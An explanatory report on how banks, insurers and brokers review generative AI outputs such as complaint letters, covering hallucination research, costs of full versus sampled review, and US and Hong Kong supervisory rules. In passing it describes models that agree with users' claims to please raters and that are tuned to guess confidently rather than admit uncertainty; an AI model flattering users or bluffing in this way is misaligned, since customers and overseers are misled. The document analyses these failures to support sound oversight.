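# Human review of generative AI outputs in financial services, and how long it should last

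## What human review of AI outputs means in a regulated firm

Human review of AI outputs means having a person check what a generative AI model has produced before a firm relies on it. Banks, insurers and investment firms review customer letters, document summaries, compliance paperwork and code this way. Review takes staff time, which reduces the savings from using the model, so a firm that starts by checking every output soon has to decide how long to continue.

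A hypothetical bank uses a model to draft 2,000 replies to customer complaints a week. A complaint handler opens each draft, checks it against the customer's file, corrects it if necessary and sends it. The errors the handler looks for depend on how the model produces text.

### What a generative model produces

A generative language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose a draft letter has reached "We will refund the fee within", and the probabilities are 60% for "five", 30% for "ten" and 10% for "fourteen". Of 1,000 letters that reach this point, about 600 will have "five" next, 300 "ten" and 100 "fourteen", even though the prompt (the instructions and documents the bank supplies)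 is the same every time.

A firm can set the software to always choose the most probable token. This removes most of the variation in its answers, though a supplier's update or a trivial change in the prompt can still alter them. The setting doesn't make the answers more accurate. If the bank's real term is ten days but the software settles on another figure, every customer is promised the wrong term, rather than most of them.

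Researchers call a fluent, plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-source model, for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

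### Why fluent text can be false

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to both stages of a model's training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns the statistical distribution of a very large body of text. Their argument sorts all plausible statements into a valid set V and an error set E, and then asks how well the model would do as a classifier on a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors. The classifier accepts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They prove that

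$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the rate at which the model generates false statements, err_iiv is its error rate on the "is it valid?" test, and δ is a calibration gap that should be small after pretraining. The fraction |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with a birthday, which has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. Spelling follows patterns, so a model classifies it well and the minimum error rate set by the bound is low. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model classifies them poorly. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

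Developers then refine the model, partly to reduce such errors. But most of the tests they use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know", so developers who tune a model to do well on these tests are tuning it to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

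A model can't work out a customer's overdraft fee from patterns in its training text, just as it can't work out a person's birthday. Banks deal with this by putting the customer's file into the prompt, which helps, but a model can also contradict its prompt. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in ten trials, although the correct answer is one. Similarly, a model's reply to a complaint could quote a £35 fee when the file shows £25.

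*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. The first is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. Because the proof concerns every possible input, it is compatible with a very low error rate on complaint letters. The second, which matters more here, is that developers train models towards answers that human raters like, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A customer who writes that a branch manager promised a refund may therefore get a draft that treats the promise as fact.

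More hopefully, larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that the probabilities they attach to answers roughly match how often those answers are right. This may not hold for letters, which are free text, and the customer doesn't see the probabilities anyway. *It's Still Not Magic* (Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, 2026) warns that AI outputs can be "useful, confident, and wrong at the same time". A bank can't work out a current model's error rate on its own letters from the theory or from the mistakes of DeepSeek-V3, which is an old model by now, so it has to measure that rate.

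### How checking a letter differs from overriding a credit score

Banks used models long before generative AI, and most of those models produce a number. A credit score, for example, estimates how likely an applicant is to default. A loan officer who disagrees can override it, for instance by lending to somebody below the cut-off and recording the reason. A year or two later, the bank can check thousands of these decisions in one table, counting how many borrowers with a 3% estimated risk defaulted and whether the officer's overrides did better or worse than the score. The current US guidance on models is still written for this kind of output. Its definition of a model, as quoted in *SR 26-2 lands* by the software vendor Roval AI, requires "quantitative estimates".

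A complaint reply might contain twenty factual claims, a decision and an apology. It has no single number that the bank can check against a later outcome, as it can check a credit score against defaults. The bank therefore has to define an error before it can count errors. A useful threshold is the material error, a mistake that would mislead a customer, colleague or regulator if nobody corrected it. A misspelt street name usually falls below this threshold and a wrong refund amount falls above it. Material errors that could cause large loss, customer harm or a breach of law are serious errors. A bank should count these separately, because one serious error can matter more than many lesser ones.

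Text can also be wrong by omission. Every sentence in a reply to a complaint may be true, but the reply may leave out the customer's right to go to an ombudsman or answer only one of two grievances. A handler who reads only the draft will edit the wording but miss the omission. To find it, the handler must read the original complaint and the file, and know what a complete reply contains. This takes longer than deciding whether to agree with a score.

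### In the loop and on the loop

Two terms describe when a person gets involved. Human-in-the-loop means that a person reviews and approves an output or action before anyone uses it or carries it out. Human-on-the-loop means that a person monitors a running system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Both definitions follow the framework that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners in November 2026, as set out in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the OCC's term for what everyone else calls AI, after a recent executive order.)

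*Generative AI in Action* (Dogra, Erras and colleagues, 2025), a report by the trade body UK Finance and the consultancy Accenture, gives an example of a human in the loop. It describes a tool for "know your customer" checks, the identity and background checks that a financial firm must make on its clients. The model extracts the required details from a client's documents, compares its output with the source material and corrects errors or blank fields. An operator then checks the quality manually before the process can close. The tool cut processing time by 90% for the relevant clients with the operator still in place.

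Fraud detection more often has a human on the loop. A system that blocks suspicious card payments has to act within moments, so an analyst watches what it blocks and steps in when it starts turning away honest customers. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* reports the views of two officials at the European Banking Authority, which writes rules for banks in the EU. Alain Otaegui, a policy expert, accepts a high degree of automation in fraud detection and customer checks but says banks must keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". His colleague Ruta Merkeviciute wants more human involvement in credit assessments, with people checking results at several points along the chain.

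How much a person checks is separate from when they check it. Under full review, a person checks every output before use, so the complaints bank reads all 2,000 drafts. If a proper check takes six minutes, that is 200 hours a week, or more than five full-time jobs. Under sampled review, a person checks only a chosen fraction. The bank might check 200 drafts at random, which takes 20 hours, and send the other 1,800 unread. It then has a human in the loop for the 200, but a human on the loop for the rest only if somebody watches the error count from the sample and can stop the letters going out.

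### Where the reviewer sits

Model risk is the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong, or that people use for something it cannot do. Banks limit this risk through a set of practices called model risk management. They list their models and record what each is for. People who did not build the model test it before use, which bankers call validation, and the bank then monitors its performance and tests it again after changes. In the United States, guidance from 2011 shaped these practices until regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the new text, which excludes generative AI and AI agents from its scope as "novel and rapidly evolving". Most of the practices still apply to generative models, but validation requires different evidence. To validate a complaint-drafting model, a bank needs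 letters that competent people have marked, rather than the record of defaults it would use for a credit score.

Financial firms commonly divide responsibility for risk among three lines of defence. The first line is the business, which runs the process and is responsible for its mistakes. The second is the risk and compliance departments, which set standards and challenge the business. The third is internal audit, which gives the board an independent view of how well the other two work.

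The person who checks a complaint reply is in the first line, works in the complaints department and probably reports to the manager who wants the backlog cleared. Even if the reviewer is conscientious, an approved letter is evidence only that somebody in the business approved it. People outside that chain of command, normally in the second line, must independently test both the model and the reviewers.

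### What firms use generative AI for, and how much a person checks

The newest official figures come from Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October 2026. It reports the fourth survey of UK firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the conduct regulator. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), though the regulators caution that the samples differ between surveys. Generative AI makes up 56% of reported systems. In Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative tools, made up 17% of use cases. The two categories are not identical, but the change in wording can hardly explain such a large rise.

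A smaller group of 105 firms completed the full survey, which included questions about AI agents. These systems produce text and also take actions, such as sending a payment. Of the 105 firms, 80% have deployed agents. DIGIT reports the following breakdown by human involvement.

| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
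| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

About 16% of firms use agents for automated customer communications, and deployments planned for the coming year would raise that to 34%. No more than 9% use or plan to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes.

These are shares of firms, not of outputs. A firm falls into the 46% whether its agent acts ten times a week or ten million times, so the table doesn't show how many drafts a person reads before release. The headline figure of 2% may also make the sector look more cautious than it is, because an agent that acts within predefined rules presumably doesn't wait for approval each time. It seems more worrying that, while 94% of the firms have a firmwide AI policy, principles or standards, only around half report ongoing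 monitoring and only around half report periodic system reviews. A firm will need both monitoring and reviews if it wants to read fewer outputs.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that 71% were adopting generative AI. The most common uses of AI of any kind, including pilots, were process automation (79%), data visualisation and software engineering (75% each) and customer support (74%). When asked about risks, 70% of firms named hallucinations and unreliable outputs, and 55% named loss of human oversight, compared with only 42% of regulators. The Centre also argues that the volume and speed of AI-written code are making manual review less effective. The adoption figures are probably too high, because participation was voluntary, answers were self-reported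 and small firms were over-represented.

Letters to customers are a fairly recent addition to the AI outputs that firms review. In May 2024, for its *Survey on Consumer Protection in respect of the Use of Big Data*, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) questioned 28 institutions that mainly serve retail customers. Only 39% were using generative AI or planning to, mostly for internal work such as summaries and translation, and just two cases involved drafting responses to customers.

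In January 2025 Dogra and colleagues described a UK firm much like the invented bank. After a pilot, the firm used a model to transcribe complaint calls, summarise the investigation, analyse customers' documents and draft both holding letters and final responses. Productivity reportedly rose by 30–40%, though that figure comes from a trade body and a consultancy with an interest in the technology, and it concerns one unnamed firm. A member of staff, not the model, still decided complaints and remained accountable for a fair outcome, so the reported gain did not depend on removing the person from the decision.

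## Why review is treated as temporary, and the case for keeping it

On 19 August 2024 the HKMA, which supervises Hong Kong's banks, sent them a circular that ties human review to the early stage of AI use. The circular, *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers "customer-facing" uses such as chatbots, targeted marketing and robo-advisers, which give automated investment advice. Shen, in the South China Morning Post, described the guidelines as non-binding, but a bank still takes a risk if it ignores its supervisor's expectations.

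### What the circular leaves undefined

The HKMA wants banks to validate their models properly and, "during the early stage of deploying customer-facing GenAI applications", to keep a human in the loop. This means that a person keeps control of the decision-making process to ensure that outputs are "accurate and not misleading". During the same stage, banks should, as far as practicable, let customers opt out of generative AI and ask for a person to intervene in a decision it has produced. A bank that can't offer an opt-out should give customers a way to request a review, and the HKMA will accept other measures that have the same effect.

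The HKMA's circular doesn't define the early stage or set a test for its end, such as a date, a minimum number of outputs or a maximum error rate. It is also unclear whether the early stage belongs to the whole sector or to each application. Elsewhere in the circular, the HKMA writes that adoption "in the banking sector is still at an early stage", which suggests a period that ends for every bank at once, even one that has just installed its first model. But the phrase about "deploying" applications suggests that each application has its own early stage. The complaints bank would then begin a new early stage when it launched a chatbot, and perhaps when it replaced the model behind its letters. Counting by application makes more sense as a safeguard, because a bank can learn little about its own complaint letters from the sector's experience with chatbots.

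The circular does not define "customer-facing" either, so a Hong Kong bank whose handlers approve every letter its model drafts could argue that the model is an internal tool and falls outside the circular. That argument is hard to sustain once letters go out unread. Cutting review could therefore bring the bank within the circular just as it stops doing the review the circular calls for.

Later HKMA statements leave open when the early stage ends, though widespread adoption evidently doesn't end it. In April 2025, Darryl Chan's *Opening remarks* at a conference on generative AI repeated the HKMA's early-stage expectation of human review and applied it to generative AI applications in general, not only customer-facing ones. Six months later, the HKMA's *Keynote Speech at "Risk & Compliance Re-imagined" Seminar* (2025) still placed the sector in its "early stages", although 75% of surveyed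 institutions had put at least one generative AI use into service or were piloting one.

One reason for the missing test may be that generative AI doesn't suit a single test. Before a bank accepts ordinary software, its staff run a user acceptance test, which the software passes or fails. According to HKMA's *Opening Remarks at FiNETech5 on “Launching the Second Cohort* (2025), banks will instead have to devise several measures for generative AI, such as accuracy, completeness and reliability, and rate outputs on them over time. The complaints model might quote the right fee in nearly every letter but leave out the ombudsman in one out of thirty. Such scores don't make it obvious when to stop checking, so the bank has to decide in advance which scores would be good enough.

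The HKMA may eventually help with that decision. Its chief executive, Eddie Yue, said in September 2026 that it was developing a toolkit to help banks and regulators judge whether a particular AI use is reliable. It is working with the Bank for International Settlements' innovation arm, the UK's FCA and the Saudi central bank. 香港中通社's *香港金管局參與開發AI工具包 料明年推出* (2026), a Chinese-language news agency report, gives early 2027 as the hoped-for launch date.

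### Whether the 2026 framework changes this

On 15 October 2026 the HKMA announced a framework called ART, for accountability, resilience and trust. Compliance Week's *Hong Kong regulator sets accountability, resilience, trust rules for bank AI* (2026) describes the framework as a set of rules, while Arthur Yuen, the HKMA's deputy chief executive, presented it as a clear basis for developing and deploying AI responsibly. The announcement coincided with the end of technical tests in the second round of the HKMA's sandbox, where banks try out generative AI under supervision. More than 60% of the use cases in that round explored AI agents.

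According to a Chinese-language report by 卢 (2026), *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI*, Yuen said banks should combine innovation, clear responsibilities, resilient operations and effective human oversight. The report does not mention the 2024 circular or an early stage. "Effective human oversight" could mean that a person reads every letter or monitors a sample, so the phrase is compatible with keeping the old wording, dropping it or replacing it.

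It is therefore unclear from public accounts of ART whether the early-stage wording still applies. It is safer to assume that it does, since a general call for effective oversight doesn't contradict a more specific expectation about new applications. A Hong Kong bank that plans to stop reviewing some of its letters should ask the HKMA.

### Three claims about what is temporary

People who call human review temporary can mean very different things. The most modest claim is that review of every output is temporary, so the complaints bank reads all 2,000 drafts for a while and later reads 200. A much stronger claim is that human oversight is temporary, so that eventually nobody samples the letters, watches the error count or can switch the model off. The most extreme claim is that human accountability is temporary, so that nobody at the bank would have to answer for a letter that wrongly denied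 a customer a refund.

The 2024 circular supports only the modest claim, and only by implication. The HKMA limits the human in the loop to the early stage but sets no time limit on accountability. It says boards and senior managers "should remain accountable for all the GenAI-driven decisions and processes". The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026) reports that Raymond Chan, the HKMA's head of enforcement, warned at a forum that year that the HKMA will never accept a bank blaming the machine for a problem with its internal controls.

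The HKMA also does not treat oversight as temporary. Yuen still listed it in October 2026, when most sandbox participants were exploring agents. The Hong Kong Government's (2024) policy statement on AI in finance likewise lists human oversight alongside privacy, accountability and operational resilience, and does not limit any of them to an early stage.

Reviewing every output, monitoring the system and being accountable for it are separate things, and confusing them leads to too little oversight or too much review. A project manager who hears that the regulator regards the human in the loop as temporary may also cut the budget for sampling and monitoring. A cautious compliance officer may conclude that because a person must always be accountable, a person must read every letter. But banks have sent automated account statements for decades without anyone reading each one first, and they have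 remained answerable for the figures.

### The case for ending review of every output

In its circular, the HKMA asks for human review because generative models can hallucinate and are hard to explain, which could make their effect on customers more significant. The most natural argument for treating review as temporary is that this reason for checking everything weakens as models improve. By April 2025, the HKMA was already reporting that, in initial tests, the best models had knowledge specific to banks' risk management.

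Some of the problem will remain as the technology matures, however. Even a very capable model depends on the customer's file for facts such as an overdraft fee. If the file is wrong or missing, a better model may be more likely to flag it, but the bank has to check that it does. Only a low error rate on the bank's own letters justifies less review, however old the technology is.

The second argument is cost. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), a letter to the editor in The Business Times, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service AI agent. Tokens, the charge for using the model, made up 20–25%. This is a second-hand figure for one kind of agent, and the letter says the split is likely to differ for others. If it is roughly right, halving spending on oversight would cut variable running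 costs by more than a third, while halving the price of the model would cut them by at most an eighth.

The comparison looks different if it starts from the work people did before. Suppose a complaint handler used to take 20 minutes to write a reply and now takes six to check one.

| How the bank produces 2,000 replies | Staff hours a week |
|---|---|
| Handlers write every reply | 667 |
| Model drafts, handlers check every reply | 200 |
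| Model drafts, handlers check 10% | 20 |

In this example the bank saves 467 hours by introducing the model with full review and another 180 by moving to a 10% sample. The extra 180 hours are worth having, but over 70% of the total saving comes before the bank drops any checks. A bank whose checks took 15 minutes would save much less with full review, because checking would take three-quarters of the time it used to spend on writing.

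Review also limits volume. A model can draft 4,000 letters as easily as 2,000, but reviewers can't suddenly double their hours. If a failed software update locks customers out of their accounts and complaints double for a month, the bank must find another 200 hours of staff time a week, let customers wait, or cut each check to three minutes. The last option is tempting because a person still approves every letter, so the official policy stays intact even though the bank has in practice reduced its review without deciding to.

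This leads to the argument that I think should worry a bank most.

Human approval can give managers false confidence. When nearly all drafts are good, a handler may read dozens in a row without finding anything to fix and stop paying close attention. Managers see a signature on every letter and assume that somebody has caught the mistakes. Unless somebody measures the catch rate, the share of material errors that reviewers find, the signatures show only that someone approved the letters.

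Officials have begun to make a similar criticism. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Risk.net) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, consider human oversight of individual outputs inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms did before adopting the technology.

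If a fee changes at the complaints bank and the fee table in the model's prompt is not updated, a handler who spots the wrong fee corrects only one letter. Five colleagues may be correcting the same mistake, or missing it. Someone responsible for the whole process would notice the repeated corrections, update the table and look for customers who had already received the wrong figure.

The executives complained that checks on individual outputs are inadequate, which is hardly permission to stop checking, and their view doesn't change any rule. The person responsible for the whole process might well decide that complaint letters still need full review, but would have to give a reason and also look after the fee table.

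The letter in The Business Times argues that oversight should depend on risk, judged by the effect on the customer, the value at stake, how easily the firm can reverse the action and how uncertain the case is. A rejected loan or a large transfer to a new recipient may need human judgment, while assembling documents within tight permissions may not. For complaints, a firm might still review every reply that refuses compensation, but only a sample of those that just acknowledge receipt.

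### The case for keeping it

Accountability is probably the most common reason people give for keeping a reviewer. It is a good argument for permanent oversight, but a weak one for permanent full review. The HKMA holds the board and senior managers accountable whether or not a handler has read the letter. A director who answers for 2,000 letters a week has to know how many are wrong and be able to stop them. The director can learn how many are wrong from a well-run sample, without having every letter reviewed.

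A customer's claim to a human hearing is only partly about accuracy. Someone who complains that a bank mishandled a dead parent's account may want a person to understand what happened, however accurate the model is and even if it would reach the same decision. Some laws require firms to honor parts of this claim, but the claim has moral force without them.

Full review satisfies the claim rather poorly. A handler who spends six minutes checking figures hasn't necessarily listened to anyone, and the customer may never learn that the handler exists. An option to speak to a person, like the HKMA's opt-out, satisfies it better, but customers have to know about it and ask. People who are ill, grieving or unsure of their English may be the least likely to ask, so the bank has reason to send some complaints to a person without waiting for a request. It's odd that the HKMA ties the opt-out to the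 early stage, since a customer's reason for wanting a person still applies after the model improves.

Rare, large losses make a better case for reading everything. Suppose one draft in 10,000 contains a serious error, and each such error costs the bank £50,000 in compensation, investigation and fines. The bank sends 104,000 letters a year, so it can expect about ten serious errors, costing £520,000. Full review takes 10,400 hours a year, which at £30 an hour costs £312,000. Leaving aside lesser errors, review pays for itself if handlers catch more than

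$$\frac{£312{,}000}{£520{,}000} = 60\%$$

of the serious errors. At a catch rate of 80%, the bank avoids £416,000 of losses and comes out £104,000 ahead. At 40% it avoids only £208,000 and would do better to spend the money on something else. These numbers are invented, but a real bank faces the same calculation, and it can't do it without knowing its reviewers' catch rate.

Sampling is a poor substitute for full review when serious errors are rare. A random 10% sample would include only about one of the ten serious errors in a year. Sampling works much better against common mistakes. If an outdated fee table spoils 5% of letters, a sample of 200 in the first week will contain about ten bad ones. A bank that replaces full review with sampling can therefore still detect most widespread faults, but it loses most of its ability to stop isolated ones. It needs some other protection against those,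 such as continuing to read every letter that involves more than a certain sum.

The last argument is that models keep changing. An error rate describes a particular model with a particular prompt, and either may change after the bank has collected its evidence. The best way to build a tool can also change. The HKMA noted in April 2025 that some banks had fine-tuned models, training them further on large numbers of past documents, to produce drafts in a set structure. With newer reasoning models, that fine-tuning may no longer be necessary. A bank that rebuilds its system in response has, in effect, a new application with no track record.

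This argument supports restoring review after a model change more clearly than never reducing it. If the bank knows when the model changes and can recall its reviewers quickly, it can review every output for a few weeks and then cut back again. If the supplier changes the model without notice, or the former reviewers have left, keeping more review in place is the cheaper precaution.

### Green's case against oversight policies

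The legal and technology scholar Ben Green criticized human review more broadly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, such as risk scores that help officials decide whether to detain a defendant. Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies require, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and their interventions can make decisions less accurate or less fair.

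His second criticism follows from this one. If oversight doesn't work, a policy that requires it can make a bad algorithm look acceptable. The agency and the vendor both point to the official who makes the final decision, and neither has to show that the algorithm is fit for use. Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve that justification.

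Green's evidence only partly applies to complaint letters. Checking a £25 fee against the customer's file ought to be easier than second-guessing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, which a judge can't look up. But a letter also contains judgments, such as whether £100 is fair compensation for three weeks without a bank card, and in assessing these the handler is in a position closer to the judge's. A handler might catch nearly all the wrong fees but few of the unfair offers, and a single catch rate for both could hide how many unfair offers were missed.

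If a model isn't safe without review and the review doesn't work, Green's argument implies that a bank should stop using the model for that task, not remove the reviewers and carry on. A private bank has no equivalent of democratic approval, but its second line of defence could demand the evidence Green asks for before launch. The same demand applies to whatever replaces the reviewers, so a bank that drops human checks because they are unproven shouldn't replace them with an untested dashboard.

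### Elish's moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, was concerned with what happens to the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, as the nearest person, takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

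One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was closed because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close. Much of the blame still fell on the operators. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Elish argues that public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes and paid less attention to how automation had shaped their skills and the situation they faced.

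Complaint handlers are under less time pressure than pilots. They can usually open the file, and a wrong fee doesn't become irreversible within minutes. If a handler has the file, the training and enough time but approves a letter without reading it, the bank can reasonably hold that person responsible. The handler's position is much more like a pilot's when a manager sets a target of three minutes a letter, or when the file on screen omits the customer's earlier complaints, because the handler then has formal control over the letter but little practical chance of finding the mistake.

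Assigning responsibility for the whole process, as the Bank of England and Financial Stability Board executives recommend, is a partial remedy. It makes a senior person answer for the time targets and the missing records. It won't help much if the bank still disciplines the reviewer first, so the bank should decide before an incident how it will treat a reviewer who followed the procedure but missed an error.

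Ending full review doesn't remove the crumple zone either. Suppose the bank starts reading only 200 of its 2,000 weekly letters and asks one supervisor to monitor the other 1,800. That supervisor is now the person closest to the letters nobody has read. If the supervisor needs a director's permission to stop them, the supervisor has less control than the handlers had, since a handler could at least correct a draft. Before the bank sends any letters unread, it should give the supervisor the power to stop them.

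## Finding out which reviews the law requires

Before a bank stops reviewing some of its AI-generated letters, it has to know why it reviews them now. A law may require human review, or a supervisor may expect it without having made a rule. Often, though, someone at the bank chose to add the review when the system went live. The bank can drop a review it chose for itself based on its own evidence alone. If a supervisor expects the review, the bank can use the same evidence to argue for a change, but the supervisor may disagree. If a law requires the review, the bank has to continue it however low the error rate is.

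The bank can list every point at which a person checks an AI output and note beside each one the exact provision, if any, that requires the check. The provision often requires less than the bank's manual does. For example, a manual might include the line "the regulator requires approval of all letters" but cite a rule that only requires the bank to investigate complaints properly. If nobody can find a provision, the review is probably the bank's own choice.

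The bank also has to look outside the rulebooks. A settlement with a regulator may commit it to certain checks for several years, and a promise to customers can bind it too. If the bank tells customers in its privacy notice that a person decides every complaint, it has to change the notice before it changes the practice, or the notice will be misleading.

### Federal guidance for US banks

In April 2026, new guidance on model risk replaced the 2011 guidance that the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. A bank whose policy still cites SR 11-7 to justify human review is relying on guidance that is no longer in effect, and it can't just cite the replacement, which excludes generative AI.

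According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They planned to ask the industry for information about its use of AI, including generative AI and agents, which suggests that they haven't finished with the subject.

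Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still face up to the technology's risks, even though regulators have signaled that it is moving too fast for definitive guidance. General American law supports this argument, because it forbids a bank to deceive its customers whether a person or a model wrote the deceptive sentence. Banks also risk private lawsuits. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that counted a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. The starting number was presumably tiny, so the percentage is a poor guide to how likely any one bank is to be sued.

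### The OCC's "super intelligence" framework

The OCC dealt with generative AI separately on 4 November 2026, in Bulletin 2026-54. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduces a framework for examiners, the officials who inspect banks. The OCC takes the term "super intelligence" from Executive Order 14434 of September 2026 and uses it for AI in general, not just AI that far exceeds human ability. The term covers even a model that only drafts letters, and it doesn't make the rules stricter.

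The framework's main principle is that control should grow with the harm a failure could do. Technical sophistication matters less. The OCC's example is a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. For human involvement in particular, Morrison Foerster list four factors that a bank may take into account:

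- the consequences of an error
- how much the system does by itself
- whether the bank can reverse the result
- how many outputs or actions there are

The first and third factors separate replies to complaints fairly well. A reply that quotes a £35 fee instead of £25 does little harm, and the bank can correct it with an apology and £10. A reply that wrongly tells a customer the bank is closing her account may cause her to miss a mortgage payment, which a later apology won't undo.

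Volume is harder to apply because high volume can be a reason either for more control or for monitoring the system instead of approving each letter. A fault in a system that sends 2,000 letters a week reaches more people than a fault in one that sends 20, but reading 2,000 letters also costs more and may tire the reviewers. Volume seems most useful as a prompt to ask how many customers a fault would reach before somebody stopped it.

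The complaints model changes position on the OCC's scale when review ends. While handlers read every draft, it resembles the sophisticated model that assists with internal drafting. Once letters go out unread, it is communicating with customers on the bank's behalf, and the bank can expect an examiner to rate it as riskier even though nobody has altered it. Morrison Foerster also note that a bank may reassess each use after a material change, and a cut in review surely counts as one.

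Morrison Foerster read the OCC's framework as creating no supervisory expectations or enforceable requirements for banks, and the OCC almost always writes about what a bank "may" or "could" do. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. Both are right, so a national bank may cut its review on its own evidence without asking the OCC, but it should expect an examiner to ask for that evidence and should write it up beforehand. It should also keep checking for new versions, because the OCC calls the framework a living document.

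The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, then had a person review, edit and approve it. Errors in the framework would be embarrassing, and there was only one document to review.

Opinion at the Federal Reserve seems to be moving in a similar direction. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI. But she was giving a speech, not issuing guidance, and a bank would still have to show that its own use is low-risk.

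### State examiners

State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). On 16 September 2026 their umbrella body, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), published an AI guide for examiners, with questions they may ask, documents they may request and tiers for rating risk. CSBS (2026) intends the guide for both state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms. It covers generative AI, according to *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026).

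A guide for examiners shows a bank what it may have to produce, though it doesn't require the bank to keep a reviewer. A small state bank is unlikely to have a specialist team, so it could use the examiners' questions to write the first draft of its file on the complaints model.

Insurers answer mainly to state regulators. *AI Governance Expectations on the Rise for Insurers Amid New Regulatory Activity* (Oliveri, Mulrow-Peattie and Eisenberg, 2026) describes these regulators as also moving towards expectations that an insurer can be examined on. It points to New York, Colorado's revised AI law and new tools from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. An insurer that sells in many states therefore needs to work out which reviews the law requires in each one.

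### Rules that name the reviewer

Brokers have much less freedom than banks. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American broker-dealers under Securities and Exchange Commission oversight, has binding rules on what firms send to the public. Since at least 2024, FINRA has held that these rules apply in the same way whether a person or a generative model writes the text.

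The rules depend on the size of the audience. Under Rule 2210, a written message sent to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a "retail communication". With some exceptions, a registered principal (a supervisor who has passed the relevant exam) must approve it before the firm uses it. This is human-in-the-loop review in the strict sense. If a model writes a newsletter about bond funds, the firm can't replace the principal with a second model, even if it shows that the first makes few mistakes.

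A message to 25 or fewer retail investors is "correspondence", and FINRA Rule 3110 lets a firm review it according to risk. A firm that doesn't read every item before sending it must train its staff in its procedures, document the training and carry out surveillance to check that staff follow the procedures. The firm must also keep a record of its reviews, and FINRA specifies that merely opening a message doesn't count as reviewing it.

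Rule 3110 is thus one of the few rules that permit sampled review and state what must accompany it. However, it predates generative AI, and training staff is only loosely comparable to testing a model.

Generative models also make the two categories harder to tell apart. A broker's model might write 200 individual replies in a month that all contain the same three paragraphs about a fund. Each reply looks like correspondence because it goes to one person, but 200 investors have received essentially the same text. A cautious firm would have a principal approve the shared paragraphs in advance and let the model vary only the rest.

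### Rules that fix the result

Some laws don't mention a reviewer but make the firm responsible for what its letters contain. The clearest American example is the refusal of credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them. It isn't enough to write that the applicant didn't meet the required score or the lender's internal standards.

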